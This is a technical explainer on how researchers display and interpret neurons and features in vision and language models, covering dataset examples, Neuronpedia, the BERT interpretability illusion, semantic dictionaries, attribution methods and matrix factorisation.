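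*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes assigning different meanings to different parts of a neuron's activation range. For each concept, the method takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the neuron's activations on examples of that concept, and assigns the concept the range from μ − τσ to μ + τσ, where τ (tau) sets the width. This works best when the means are far apart. In the invented case, with τ = 1, ears get a range of roughly 1.1 to 5.6 and handbags 0.8 to 3.8, so an activation of 3 could indicate either. The method also needs labelled examples, so it can link the neuron to handbags only if someone has already thought to label them.

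### Near misses

Even a grid with examples from every activation band omits the photographs that don't activate the neuron. Nine photographs of spaniels can't show whether a channel detects drooping ears, dogs or animals in general. Adding a few photographs of dogs with pointed ears that produce zero activation would narrow this down considerably.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that most bad descriptions of neurons are either too generic or too specific. "Animals" is too generic for a neuron that fires only on dogs, and near misses show this because they are other animals that leave the neuron inactive. If a neuron fires on all cats, "black cat" is too specific. Examples from lower activation bands can help show this if the other cats activate the neuron less strongly.

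Contrast can also come from images that make the neuron fire but don't fit the current description. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses descriptions that combine several concepts. To show what one concept adds, its method draws two random sets of images from a chosen activation range. In the first set, the concept is present and the full description fits, while in the second, the neuron fires although a shortened description doesn't fit. Masks mark the concept in the first set and the active area in the second. If someone proposed "drooping ear" as the description of the invented channel, this kind of comparison would show handbags next to ears.

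Examples that don't activate a neuron can't replace ones that activate it strongly. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared explanations based on five of a neuron's top 20 inputs with explanations based on five inputs picked at random from 23,000. Each explanation was scored on how well it predicted the neuron's activations on other inputs. For neurons that respond to text, the score was 0.24 with top inputs and 0.15 with random ones. For neurons that respond to images, the scores were closer, at 0.16 and 0.14. The comparison is little help in judging sampling by bands, because the test inputs came from the same top 20, which favours explanations based on top inputs.

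The same bias affects studies in which people rate a description of a neuron by looking at its top inputs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) argues that these ratings can't show whether the description fits inputs that activate the neuron more weakly, or whether everything that matches the description makes the neuron fire. It proposes measuring the correlation between description and activation over all inputs instead.

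### Text snippets

For a language model, the examples are passages of text. The computer records the neuron's activation at every token, finds the tokens where it is strongest and shows each with some of the surrounding text. Shading marks how strong the activation is at each token.

Examples need to include the surrounding text, because a list of top tokens can make different features look identical. For example, one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries contains over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. A feature in another of their dictionaries responds to "the" in mathematical writing.

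When the reader is another language model, text markings have to replace the shading. *Circuit Insights* describes two kinds. One pairs each token with a number from 0 to 10, as in "the, 2; most, 10". The other, MaxAct\*, puts angle brackets around active tokens, with more brackets for stronger activation.

Displays for text often also include a histogram, a bar chart of how many tokens fall at each level of activation. Bricken and colleagues coloured their histograms by a simple automatic test of the text, such as whether it was in Arabic script. Viewers can then see the proportion of Arabic rise with activation, which a handful of snippets would show only roughly.

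The second is a list of the tokens the feature makes more likely to come next. Multiplying a feature's direction by the weights between its layer and the model's output gives each token in the vocabulary a number called its logit weight. If the direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the combined weights for the token "Dashboard" are (2, 1), the logit weight is 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. The feature promotes tokens with positive logit weights and suppresses those with negative ones.

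Autoencoder training doesn't use these effects, so they provide a partly independent check on the snippets. One of Bricken and colleagues' features fires on DNA sequences written in the letters A, T, C and G, and the tokens it promotes most include "AGT" and "GCC". The calculation of these effects is fairly accurate because their model had only one layer. In a deeper model, later layers can change a feature's effect before it reaches the output.

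Bricken and colleagues also removed each feature's contribution and recalculated the model's predictions. They underlined tokens in blue if the feature had helped to predict them and in red if it had made them harder to predict. A reader can see in one snippet both what makes the feature fire and how it affects the model's predictions.

### Neuronpedia and OpenAI Microscope

Bricken and colleagues gave every feature its own page, with snippets from each activation interval, a histogram and the words the feature promotes. The largest current collection of such pages is Neuronpedia, an open-source site that Johnny Lin launched in 2023. As of August 2026, it covers models from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and lets visitors search over 50 million features and other directions. A feature's page shows its top activations, the words it promotes and suppresses, and its density (the share of tokens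 on which it fires). Visitors can also type their own text and see how the feature responds.

On Neuronpedia's page for feature 20156 in layer 9 of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, for example, the most strongly promoted tokens are versions of "dashboard", with logit weights of up to 2.17, while the strongest suppression is only −0.36. The feature's density is 0.003%. The examples come from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens in total. If the density refers to the same text, the feature fired on about 90 tokens.

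Two AI models explained this feature, one simply as "dashboard" and the other as references to a dashboard interface or related components in code. The second explanation is too specific if the feature also fires on mentions of a car's dashboard, which anyone can check by typing in a sentence about one.

These automatic explanations deserve some suspicion. In one setting that Neuronpedia documents, the explaining model receives 24 tokens around the strongest activation, the strongest token and the ten most promoted words. It receives no examples from the middle of the activation range, so its explanation, like a top-nine grid, can miss what produces moderate activations. For one feature of Gemma-3-27B-IT, the published explanation consists of the explaining model's notes on its task, including a reminder to be concise.

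Promoted words can be uninformative too. For a feature in layer 40 of the same model, Neuronpedia lists top promoted tokens with weights of about 0.41, no larger than the 0.42 of the most suppressed tokens, and neither list has an obvious theme.

For image models, the best-known collection is OpenAI Microscope, released in 2020. It published pictures for every significant layer and neuron of eight vision models, each with its own link. Someone making a claim about InceptionV1's car detector could link to it and to the window and wheel detectors that feed into it, and others could check the claim within seconds. Producing such pictures from scratch can take hundreds of GPU hours. InfoQ (2020) reported that Microscope also showed the real images that made each neuron fire strongly, and plots of the neuron's responses to families of artificial images.

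OpenAI's announcement was still online and linked to Microscope in August 2026, but that doesn't guarantee the tool works. The InceptionV1 viewer and the CLIP collection mentioned above each offer similar material for one model.

### One neuron in four datasets

Sampling from the whole activation range doesn't help if the dataset lacks the relevant examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a single dataset can mislead researchers trying to interpret BERT, a language model from Google. Their first dataset suggested clear meanings for many neurons, but many of those meanings disappeared when they used a second dataset.

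Neuron 221 in the last layer is their main example. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activate it most are about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages selected for a question-answering dataset, the top sentences begin with a date and describe an event. In novels, they describe characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Any one of these lists, seen alone, would have looked like convincing evidence of what the neuron responds to.

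The team then ran a blind test with these three datasets and a random sample of Wikipedia, 624,712 sentences in all. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any property that several of the sentences shared. They knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether it contained top examples or random sentences. Some of the top examples belonged to random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons in the layer.

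| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both found a pattern | Only one found a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. They found fewer patterns in random sentences, which suggests they were not just imagining them. But they found patterns as readily in the top examples for random directions as in those for neurons, so a coherent set of top examples is no evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

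The neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied are the final numbers BERT produces for a marker token at the start of each sentence. No step like ReLU acts on those numbers one by one, so they would hardly qualify as neurons under the stricter definition that Elhage and colleagues use. This makes the result for random directions less surprising, and it makes the study weaker evidence about neurons that do have such a step.

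Geometry partly explains the illusion. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have a topic in common. Similarly, people in the ten most north-westerly towns of a country may well share a dialect because the towns are close together, but "north-west" doesn't mean that dialect, and the ten most north-westerly towns of another country will share a different one. The four datasets also occupy separate regions, distinct enough for a simple classifier to tell them apart. Differences between annotators added to the confusion. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

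In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest made up 48% of all top examples, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed that 1%, and even when they removed the furthest 10%.

Some directions did have a meaning that held across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into fifths by activation and counted how often each common token occurred in each fifth. By chance, the count should rise or fall steadily from the first fifth to the last for 1.7% of neuron-token pairs. It did so for 23% to 30% of pairs in single datasets, and for 1.9% in all four datasets at once, which is small but far above what chance would produce across four separate datasets. The tokens that most often showed this pattern included "can", "is" and "if". A reader is unlikely to notice that "if" is slightly more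 common than usual in ten sentences about songs, so top examples would hide even the meanings that hold across datasets.

### Several datasets, kept apart

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Each dataset needs its own row or grid, because merging the examples can hide the pattern from one dataset. When the team compared a neuron's ten strongest activations in one dataset with its ten strongest in another, the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, a merged top ten would come entirely from one dataset.

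The major collections draw their examples from different texts. Neuronpedia's dashboard feature has examples from the Pile, a large mixture of texts. Its pages for Llama Scope, a set of features for Llama-3.1-8B, use SlimPajama, while its newer pages for Gemma 3 use about 122 million tokens of conversations with chatbots. If a Gemma 3 feature seems to respond more to requests and apologies than a Llama feature does, the source of the text is one possible reason.

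The examples may also come from text that differs from the model's training data. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, noticed that OpenAI's viewer for its own SAE features drew its examples from the Pile because the company was not showing its internal training data. One feature he found seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions and information passed to the Admiralty. The feature could respond to a real mixture of topics, or to a broader theme that the Pile barely covers. Examples from a second dataset would help to decide which.

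Bricken and colleagues also tested whether a pattern comes from the model or from the text. They shuffled the weights of their language model and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of the new features fired on single tokens such as "file" or "nature", and they couldn't make much sense of the rest. They concluded that training had given the model structure that isn't in the text alone, though this rests on their own reading of the features.

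A display can use several datasets without getting larger. The 15 pictures for the ear-and-handbag channel could fill three rows, one per dataset, with one picture from each of the five bands in every row. If all three datasets contained the same mixture of ears and handbags, the chance of missing the handbags would still be about 3%. If the mixtures differed, the rows would look different, and a viewer would know not to trust any single row.

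## Pairing each activation with its picture and sorting by size

Once every channel has a picture, a program can show each picture beside that channel's activation for a particular photograph. Google's March 2018 announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* explained that the group tried this because its work a year earlier had shown what individual neurons detect, but not how they connect to what the network does in practice.

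Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues proposed the semantic dictionary, which pairs each activation with a picture of what its neuron responds to and sorts the pairs by the size of the activation. Team members Ian Johnson and Chris Olah coined the name. Dataset examples would also work as pictures, but the team chose optimised images to avoid misleading objects that appear alongside what the neuron detects, such as the branch a bird sits on.

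### Pictures or words

Replacing the pictures in such a dictionary with words would save space, but *Building Blocks* argues that it would lose information. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how long and droopy the ears are and in what surrounds them. If each were labelled "floppy ear", a viewer would see the same entry several times and might think it was a mistake. Other detectors respond to things people recognise easily but have no common name for, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

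Automatic labels can also disagree. In an example from *LINE*, three methods labelled the same neuron "aquatic biome", "snorkeling" and "coelenterate" (the group that includes jellyfish). Someone who saw only one of these labels wouldn't know the others were possible, while a few photographs would show the underwater scenes without settling which label is right.

The main advantage of labels is that a computer can search and count them. A patient person can find every dog detector among 528 pictures, but a language model has too many neurons to look through by hand. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, published a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that people could search the neurons in ordinary language. On automated measures, these descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

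A label is also specific enough to test. *LINE* used an image generator to remove only the labelled object from photographs. Removing the volcano or the steam train cut the activation of the neuron with that label to nearly zero.

But searching is only useful if the labels are right. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports a test of descriptions GPT-4 wrote for a language model's neurons. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect on the relevant behaviour as neurons chosen at random, so the labels usually wouldn't have helped anyone decide which neurons to edit. The exception was neurons for numerical expressions.

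A display can include both pictures and labels, with a label printed under each picture, so that people can use the label to find a neuron and then judge the neuron by its picture.

### From a photograph to four pictures

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues released code for the display along with *Building Blocks*. For GoogLeNet's layer mixed4d, it works like this:

1. Run a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels through the network and record every activation in the layer.
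2. Take the activation vector at one position, which is a list of 528 numbers.
3. Sort the numbers from largest to smallest and keep the first four, together with their channel numbers.
4. Cut each channel's picture out of a prepared sheet.
5. Draw a bar next to each picture to show the activation.

The sheet holds all 528 pictures in rows of 22, each 110 pixels wide and high. For example, channel 479 is in column 17 of row 21, counting from zero, because 21 × 22 + 17 = 479. Its picture therefore starts 1,870 pixels from the left edge and 2,310 from the top. Preparing the sheets takes a few hours on a graphics processor, but looking up a picture takes almost no time.

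The code multiplies the activation by 110 and divides by 1,000 to get the size of the bar in pixels. An activation of 500 gives a bar of 55 pixels, half the height of the picture, and an activation of 20 gives one of about 2 pixels. All the bars use this scale, so viewers can compare them between positions and between photographs. The display prints no number beside the bar, but a number alone wouldn't help much because activations have no units, as Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*.

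The display first shows the four pictures for the position with the strongest single activation in the layer. Moving the pointer to another position on the photograph shows its four pictures instead.

Showing only the four largest activations at each position leaves out nearly all of the layer. In *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014), Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, who designed GoogLeNet, list the layer now called mixed4d as having 14 by 14 positions and 528 channels, which makes 103,488 activations. Four at each of the 196 positions is 784, or 0.76% of the total, and a reader has to move the pointer to every position to see them all. Many of the missing activations are zero, so omitting them loses little. But the fifth-largest activation at a position is also left out, even if it is 299 and the fourth is 300.

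### Three ways to sort

The top four depend on how the program sorts. Suppose the spaniel on the lawn has a tennis ball beside it, and three channels fire at a position near its head. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Channel | Activation | Percentile within the channel | Gradient of the spaniel logit | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, grass | 300 | 55th | 0.004 | +1.2 |
| B, tennis ball | 90 | 99.8th | −0.01 | −0.9 |
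| C, drooping ear | 150 | 80th | 0.02 | +3.0 |

Sorting by activation gives the order A, C, B. Channel A comes first although 300 is ordinary for it, and B comes last although 90 is close to its highest recorded value. This ranking shows which detectors produce the largest numbers here.

A weakness of sorting by raw size is that, with ReLU, the order depends partly on a scale that has no effect on the network's behaviour. If we doubled every weight going into channel B, along with any constant in its sum, and halved every weight coming out, B's activation would rise from 90 to 180 and overtake C's. The next layer would still receive the same contribution from B, so the network would classify every photograph as before. B's percentile and attribution would also stay the same.

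Sorting by percentile gives B, C, A. The percentile is the share of the channel's activations in a dataset that are lower than the current one, so this ranking puts what is unusual about the photograph first. It suits someone who has already looked at many photographs of lawns and doesn't need the grass pointed out.

Percentiles rank faint responses too high in channels that rarely fire. If a channel is silent at 99% of positions, an activation of 2 is already in the top 1% and would outrank the grass. One solution is to calculate the percentile only over positions where the channel fires. Another is to divide the activation by the channel's highest activation in the dataset, which keeps faint responses low in the list.

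Sorting by attribution gives C, A, B. This ranks them by how much they contributed to a particular output, here the logit for the spaniel class. For "tennis ball", B would probably come first. The same photograph has a different list for each of the network's thousand classes, so a display has to state which class it is showing.

A figure can show all three kinds of information by sorting the pictures by one and marking the others. For example, the pictures could be sorted by attribution, each with a bar for its activation and a tick on the bar at the channel's 99th percentile.

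### Estimating a channel's contribution

*Building Blocks* uses a simple estimate of attribution:

attribution = a × ∂L/∂a

Here a is the activation, L is the logit, and ∂L/∂a is the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes as the activation rises. In the table, raising channel C's activation by 1 would raise the spaniel logit by 0.02. If that rate stayed constant down to zero, removing the activation of 150 would lower the logit by 150 × 0.02 = 3. This is a linear approximation because it assumes a constant rate.

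The assumption is exactly true in mixed5b, GoogLeNet's last mixed layer, because only an average over the layer's 49 positions and a weighted sum separate it from the logits. If a channel's weight for the class is 0.5, the gradient for one of its neurons is 0.5/49, and an activation of 98 contributes 1 to the class's logit. Several more layers separate mixed4d from the logits, so the gradient can change as the activation falls to zero.

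*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes errors that arise when attribution is based on the gradient. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 2 and a later step caps it at 1. Raising the activation slightly doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and so is the attribution. But reducing the activation to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

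The estimate can also be too high. Suppose a later step passes on only the amount by which an activation exceeds 1. An activation of 1.1 then produces an output of 0.1. The gradient is 1, so the estimated contribution is 1.1, eleven times the real one.

Dhamdhere and colleagues propose conductance, a measure that adds up the effects along a path from a blank input, such as a black image, to the real one. In the first example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. In the second example, the gradient is 1 only for the last eleventh of the path, which gives 0.1.

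Conductance was slow to compute at first. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved that a simpler calculation on the hidden layer gives the same total. They also tested DeepLIFT, an older, faster method that did well but lacks some of conductance's mathematical guarantees.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues didn't think any existing attribution method was quite right, so they designed their displays to work with a better one if it came along. They had to repair the gradients when attributing an output to positions in the image. GoogLeNet's pooling steps pass on only the largest of several neighbouring activations, so the largest gets the whole gradient and the others get none. They instead divided the gradient among all of them in proportion to their activations.

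### How the rankings compare in tests

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several rankings on GoogLeNet. In one test, they took the top ten channels for each of 100 photographs, removed each channel individually, and measured how far the logit of the predicted class fell. In another, they used each ranking to choose a few channels and trained a classifier to distinguish five classes using only those channels. They averaged the accuracies over four sets of five classes, where guessing would give 20%.

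| Ranking | Correlation with the effect of removal | Accuracy with 5 channels | Accuracy with 20 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 47% | 60% |
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 | 57% | 84% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 69% | 88% |

The correlations are biased towards activation × gradient, as Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge, because removing one channel at a time is almost exactly what that product estimates. The classifier test doesn't have this bias, and conductance does best on it. Raw activation does worst on both. At least in this network, then, the top of a semantic dictionary is a poor guide to the reasons behind a classification, though it does show what fired most strongly.

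In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) used 20 random classes and the ImageNet validation photographs to check whether activation × gradient, summed over a whole layer, matches the logit. The sum tracked the logit closely for most hidden layers of the networks they tried, but poorly for the pixels. This fits the experience in *Building Blocks* that attribution to high-level detectors is more consistent than attribution to pixels. It is weaker evidence that any single entry in the list is accurate, since errors of +1 and −1 in two channels cancel in the sum.

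### One picture for every strength of response

A semantic dictionary shows the same picture for a channel however strongly the channel fires, which can mislead readers. For the invented ear-and-handbag channel, one in four photographs that produce an activation between 4 and 6 shows a handbag, but the dictionary still displays an ear.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small part of its effect on the network. Weaker activations often come from very different inputs, which can't be reliably predicted from the inputs behind the strongest ones. Most pictures in a dictionary depict the highest activations, so they are least accurate for the weaker activations that account for most of the neuron's effect.

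One solution is to store dataset examples from each activation band and show one from the band that the current activation falls in. For a photograph with an activation of 5, the viewer would see an example from the band between 4 and 6, which includes some handbags.

The pictures are also equally vivid however strongly a channel fires. At an activation of 20, the bar is 2 pixels high, but the ear beside it is as large and sharp as it would be at 500. The display is accurate, but people look at pictures before bars, so a channel that barely responded can seem as important as one that fired strongly.

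Making each picture's area proportional to its activation would help. A channel at 400 would then get a picture of 110 by 110 pixels, and a channel at 100 would get one of 55 by 55. *Building Blocks* does something similar in its overviews of a whole photograph, where the area of each cell reflects the combined strength of the activations at that position. Carter and colleagues instead use transparency to fade pictures that contribute little to a chosen class. Fading has the advantage that weak entries don't become too small to make out.

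### What a short list leaves out

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues recognised that the cut-off was a problem. They estimated that a person would need hours to understand the long tail of channels that each affect the output slightly, but these small effects can add up. If the top four channels each raise a logit by 0.5 and another 150 channels each lower it by 0.01, the list shows a gain of 2 while the whole layer adds only 0.5.

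How much a short list misses in a real network depends on what people expect from it. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed GoogLeNet's channels in order of conductance until the classification changed. They had to remove 3.7 channels on average, out of 5,484 across the layers they studied, and more than ten for only 3 of the 100 photographs. On this evidence, a list of four or five channels is quite a good summary.

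In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test using simple grammar, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by attribution, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activations. They had to keep about 200 neurons to restore almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. That is a tiny fraction of the model's neurons, but fifty times as many as a list of four.

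Differences between the models and tasks explain some of the gap, but the two experiments also measure different things. Removing a few neurons can disrupt a classification even if those neurons couldn't produce it on their own. A short list of neurons may therefore be enough to show what a classification depends on, but far too short to explain how the network arrived at it.

The right length also varies between networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that relatively many channels influenced every prediction in a second network, which classified reviews as positive or negative. A fixed limit of four channels would leave out much more there than in GoogLeNet. It would be better to list channels until they account for a set share of the total size of the attributions, such as 80%, and to print how many are left out.

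Carter and colleagues describe two filters for choosing what to show in a display for one class. The first keeps only activations that support the chosen class more than they support any other. The second keeps all activations whose support for the class exceeds a threshold. For "fireboat", they found windows, cranes and water in mixed4d. The windows strongly supported "fireboat" but supported "streetcar" even more, so the first filter would remove them. The second would keep them, along with other evidence that "fireboat" shares with many classes.

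### Missing evidence

Szegedy and colleagues used ReLU after every convolution in GoogLeNet, so a semantic dictionary of this network shows no negative activations. A channel's activation is zero when the photograph contains nothing relevant to it, but also when something in the photograph strongly suppressed it and its weighted sum came to −200.

Attribution recovers some evidence against a class, such as the tennis ball's −0.9. A list of only the four largest values would drop that evidence again, so a display of attributions should include both the top and bottom of the ranking.

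Evidence from a feature's absence is harder to show. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) found that such evidence is common in image classifiers, especially where classes look alike. To recognise an Irish setter, it helps a classifier to detect a setter's features and also to check that a Sussex spaniel's features are missing.

Suppose a neuron takes the activation of a setter-coat channel, subtracts that of a spaniel-ear channel and applies ReLU. A setter with a coat activation of 5 and an ear activation of 0 gives the neuron an activation of 5. If the ear activation were 4, the neuron's activation would be 1. A picture that maximises this neuron shows a setter's coat and no spaniel's ear, so a viewer can't tell that the ear matters.

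Attribution misses it too, because the formula multiplies the activation by the gradient. On the photograph of the setter, the ear channel has an activation of 0 and a gradient of −1, so its attribution is 0. An inactive channel always scores zero, however much its inactivity helped.

Hesse and colleagues suggest calculating the attribution for "setter" on photographs of other dogs. On a spaniel with an ear activation of 4, the channel scores −4, which shows that the ear counts as evidence against a setter. Noisy gradients can also produce negative scores, so a single one isn't proof. They also suggest making a second picture for the neuron itself that minimises the weighted sum before ReLU, which would show a spaniel's ear.

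Hamblin and colleagues doubt that such minimising inputs explain much. ReLU discards negative values, so training doesn't reward very negative sums, and the inputs that produce them may be arbitrary. In GoogLeNet's first layer, the photographs that suppress a neuron most look like colour-reversed versions of those that excite it. In later layers, the two sets seem unrelated, and people in the researchers' experiment could no longer predict one from the other.

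An alternative is to look for photographs that excite and suppress a neuron at the same time. A duck's bill might activate a banana detector if negative weights didn't cancel the effect, so a photograph of a duck shows what those weights are for. In a semantic dictionary, the banana detector would be missing from the duck's list. But superposition can produce the same mixture of excitation and suppression in a photograph that has nothing to do with the neuron.

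In many language models, even the sign of an activation needs careful interpretation. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) studied models whose neurons multiply two numbers, each of which can be positive or negative. The four combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions. Two negative numbers and two positive numbers both give a positive product, so sorting by the final activation can put two different functions under one picture.

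Sorting by absolute size keeps strong negative activations, but each neuron then needs a separate picture or set of snippets for its negative side. For a small model trained on Python code, Neuronpedia has a special page layout that shows the strongest positive and negative activations side by side. One neuron's positive examples are the keyword "for", and its negative examples are the function "sorted". The positive examples alone would not show how the neuron responds to "sorted".

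### Why GoogLeNet is a favourable case

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues wrote that semantic dictionaries show what each neuron detects. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) lists this among researchers' expectations of feature visualisation. The expectation depends on two assumptions stated in *Building Blocks*: that a neuron has a fairly consistent meaning across photographs, and that its picture represents that meaning accurately.

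The team used GoogLeNet in its demonstrations because the network's neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though the team didn't know why. Before relying on the pictures, they made some without a learned prior, looked at real examples from across the activation range, and tried to produce varied pictures for the same neuron. They still found many neurons with no clear meaning, including polysemantic ones. They think a detector can be useful without being perfect, but that a display shouldn't give its users false beliefs about the network.

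Other networks can be much less readable. At the rates that Zhou and colleagues found for DINOv3, a list of four neurons would contain about one readable picture on average, and a list of four sparse-autoencoder features about three. The same display works for features, since it can pair any set of directions with pictures.

Carter and colleagues, some of whom had worked on *Building Blocks*, later pointed out that networks rarely use neurons in isolation. They compared neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which reveal less about English than the words they form. Even when every picture is clear, a sorted list presents the four strongest neurons one by one and leaves the viewer to work out which belong together.

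## Reducing a whole layer to a readable display

Reading all of GoogLeNet's layer mixed4d for a single photograph would mean going through 196 sorted lists, one per position, each with up to 528 pictures. A display that fits on a screen has to merge or omit most of those 103,488 activations, and readers can make different mistakes depending on how it does this.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* starts with two natural ways to slice the cube of activations. Merging all the channels at each position leaves 196 items and shows where the layer detected something. Merging all the positions of each channel leaves 528 items and shows which detectors fired. Neither can show that a floppy-ear detector fired on the dog's head. A display of single neurons could, but it would have far too many items.

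### One picture for each position

An activation grid merges the channels at each position into one picture, optimised for that position's whole activation vector. If the vector at the spaniel's head has large entries for ears, snouts and fur, the picture blends all three. The 196 pictures are arranged to match their positions in the photograph, so a reader can take in the whole scene at a glance. However, the reader can't tell which channels contributed to a picture, or whether an ear comes from one strong detector or several weak ones.

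The optimiser usually makes such a picture by maximising the dot product **h** · **v**, where **v** is the vector recorded from the photograph and **h** is the vector that the new image produces. The dot product multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. An image can score well by exciting one channel strongly and ignoring the others. If **v** = (4, 3), an image that produces **h** = (10, 0) scores 40, while one that produces **h** = (6, 4.5) scores only 37.5, even though its entries are in the same ratio as those of **v**.

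In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues use a target that gives more weight to the mixture:

score = (**h** · **v**) × cos(**h**, **v**)ⁿ

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors have the same mixture and smaller when their mixtures differ. It is 0.8 for (10, 0) and 1 for (6, 4.5), so with n = 1 the scores become 32 and 37.5, and the vector with the right mixture has the higher score.

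If the optimiser makes every picture in a grid independently, some dog snouts may face left and their neighbours right, which is distracting. *Activation Grids*, a code notebook that accompanies *Building Blocks*, therefore builds each picture from its own image plus a blend of six shared images. Positions with similar vectors get similar blends, so their pictures tend to look alike, though the optimiser can still produce any image at any position. If all the snouts in a grid face left, some of that agreement comes from the procedure and not from the network.

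### Scaling each cell by magnitude

A basic activation grid draws every cell at the same size, however strongly the neurons at that position fired. Suppose the activation vector is (3, 4, 0) on the dog's face and (0.3, 0.4, 0) on a blurred hedge behind it. The vectors differ only in scale, so the same image has the highest dot product with both, and both cells show much the same vivid dog's face. A reader would wrongly infer that the network detected a dog in the hedge as strongly as on the dog itself.

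*Building Blocks* corrects this by making the area of each cell proportional to the magnitude of its vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. The magnitudes here are 5 and 0.5, so the hedge's cell has a tenth of the other cell's area and a little under a third of its width.

Magnitude has the same weaknesses as sorting by raw activation. It doesn't show what affected the classification, and channels whose activations usually span a large range dominate it.

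### One picture and one map for each channel

The channel view keeps the detectors separate, showing each channel's picture with a heat map of where the channel fired. *Building Blocks* shows pictures for the channels that contribute most to a chosen class, and pointing at a picture lays its channel's heat map over the photograph.

All 528 heat maps together contain every activation in the layer, so the display loses information only when it is shortened. Shortening it requires a single number for each channel, and that number can hide large differences. For example, a channel with an activation of 196 at one position and zero elsewhere has the same total as a channel with an activation of 1 at all 196 positions, although the first responds strongly to something in one small area and the second responds weakly everywhere.

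The heat maps would distinguish these two channels if they shared a scale, as other small multiples do. If each map were scaled to its own maximum, the channel that barely responded would appear at full brightness across the whole photograph.

The channel view is also repetitive. The ear, snout and fur channels all activate on the dog's head, so the reader sees three nearly identical maps and has to notice that they belong together. *Building Blocks* notes that many channels and positions are correlated in this way, so merging them loses less information.

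### Groups from matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) finds such groups automatically. It first flattens the cube into a matrix **A** with one row per position and one column per channel, which for mixed4d is 196 by 528. It then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to the original:

**A** ≈ **HW**, with no negative entries in **H** or **W**

Each row of **W** defines one group as a mixture of channels. Each column of **H** gives the strength of one group at every position. The algorithm adjusts both matrices to minimise the sum of the squared differences between **A** and **HW**. The user chooses the number of groups, k.

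Here is an invented layer with four positions and three channels, along with its factorisation into two groups.

| Position | Ear | Snout | Grass | Strength of group 1 | Strength of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the head | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Edge of the head | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Chin resting on the lawn | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Group 1 is (2, 1, 0), or two parts ear to one part snout, and group 2 is (0, 0, 1), which is only grass. The chin's activations are 1 × (2, 1, 0) + 4 × (0, 0, 1) = (2, 1, 4). The display shows each group as a picture and a map. An optimiser makes the picture from the group's row of **W**, and the map is the group's column of **H**, rearranged into the layout of the photograph. The display therefore has two group maps instead of three channel maps, and it shows that the ear and snout channels are active together.

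Unlike this example, a real layer doesn't fit perfectly. Six groups reduce mixed4d's 103,488 activations to 4,344 numbers: 196 × 6 for the maps and 6 × 528 for the mixtures. The display omits whatever doesn't fit the six groups. Doubling every entry of a group and halving its map leaves their product unchanged, so the brightness of different maps can be compared only if the program fixes the scale of the groups.

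NMF allows no negative numbers, which suits networks with ReLU, whose activations are never negative. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) compares NMF with principal component analysis, an older method that allows negative entries and whose groups can therefore cancel one another out. A patch of lawn might come out as a large amount of "dog and grass" minus a large amount of "dog", which is hard to read. *Building Blocks* reports that NMF described the activations less efficiently but gave more meaningful groups.

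The same team noted that factorising the attributions instead of the activations would give groups that best describe what caused the classification, and factorising the gradient would give groups that best describe what would change it.

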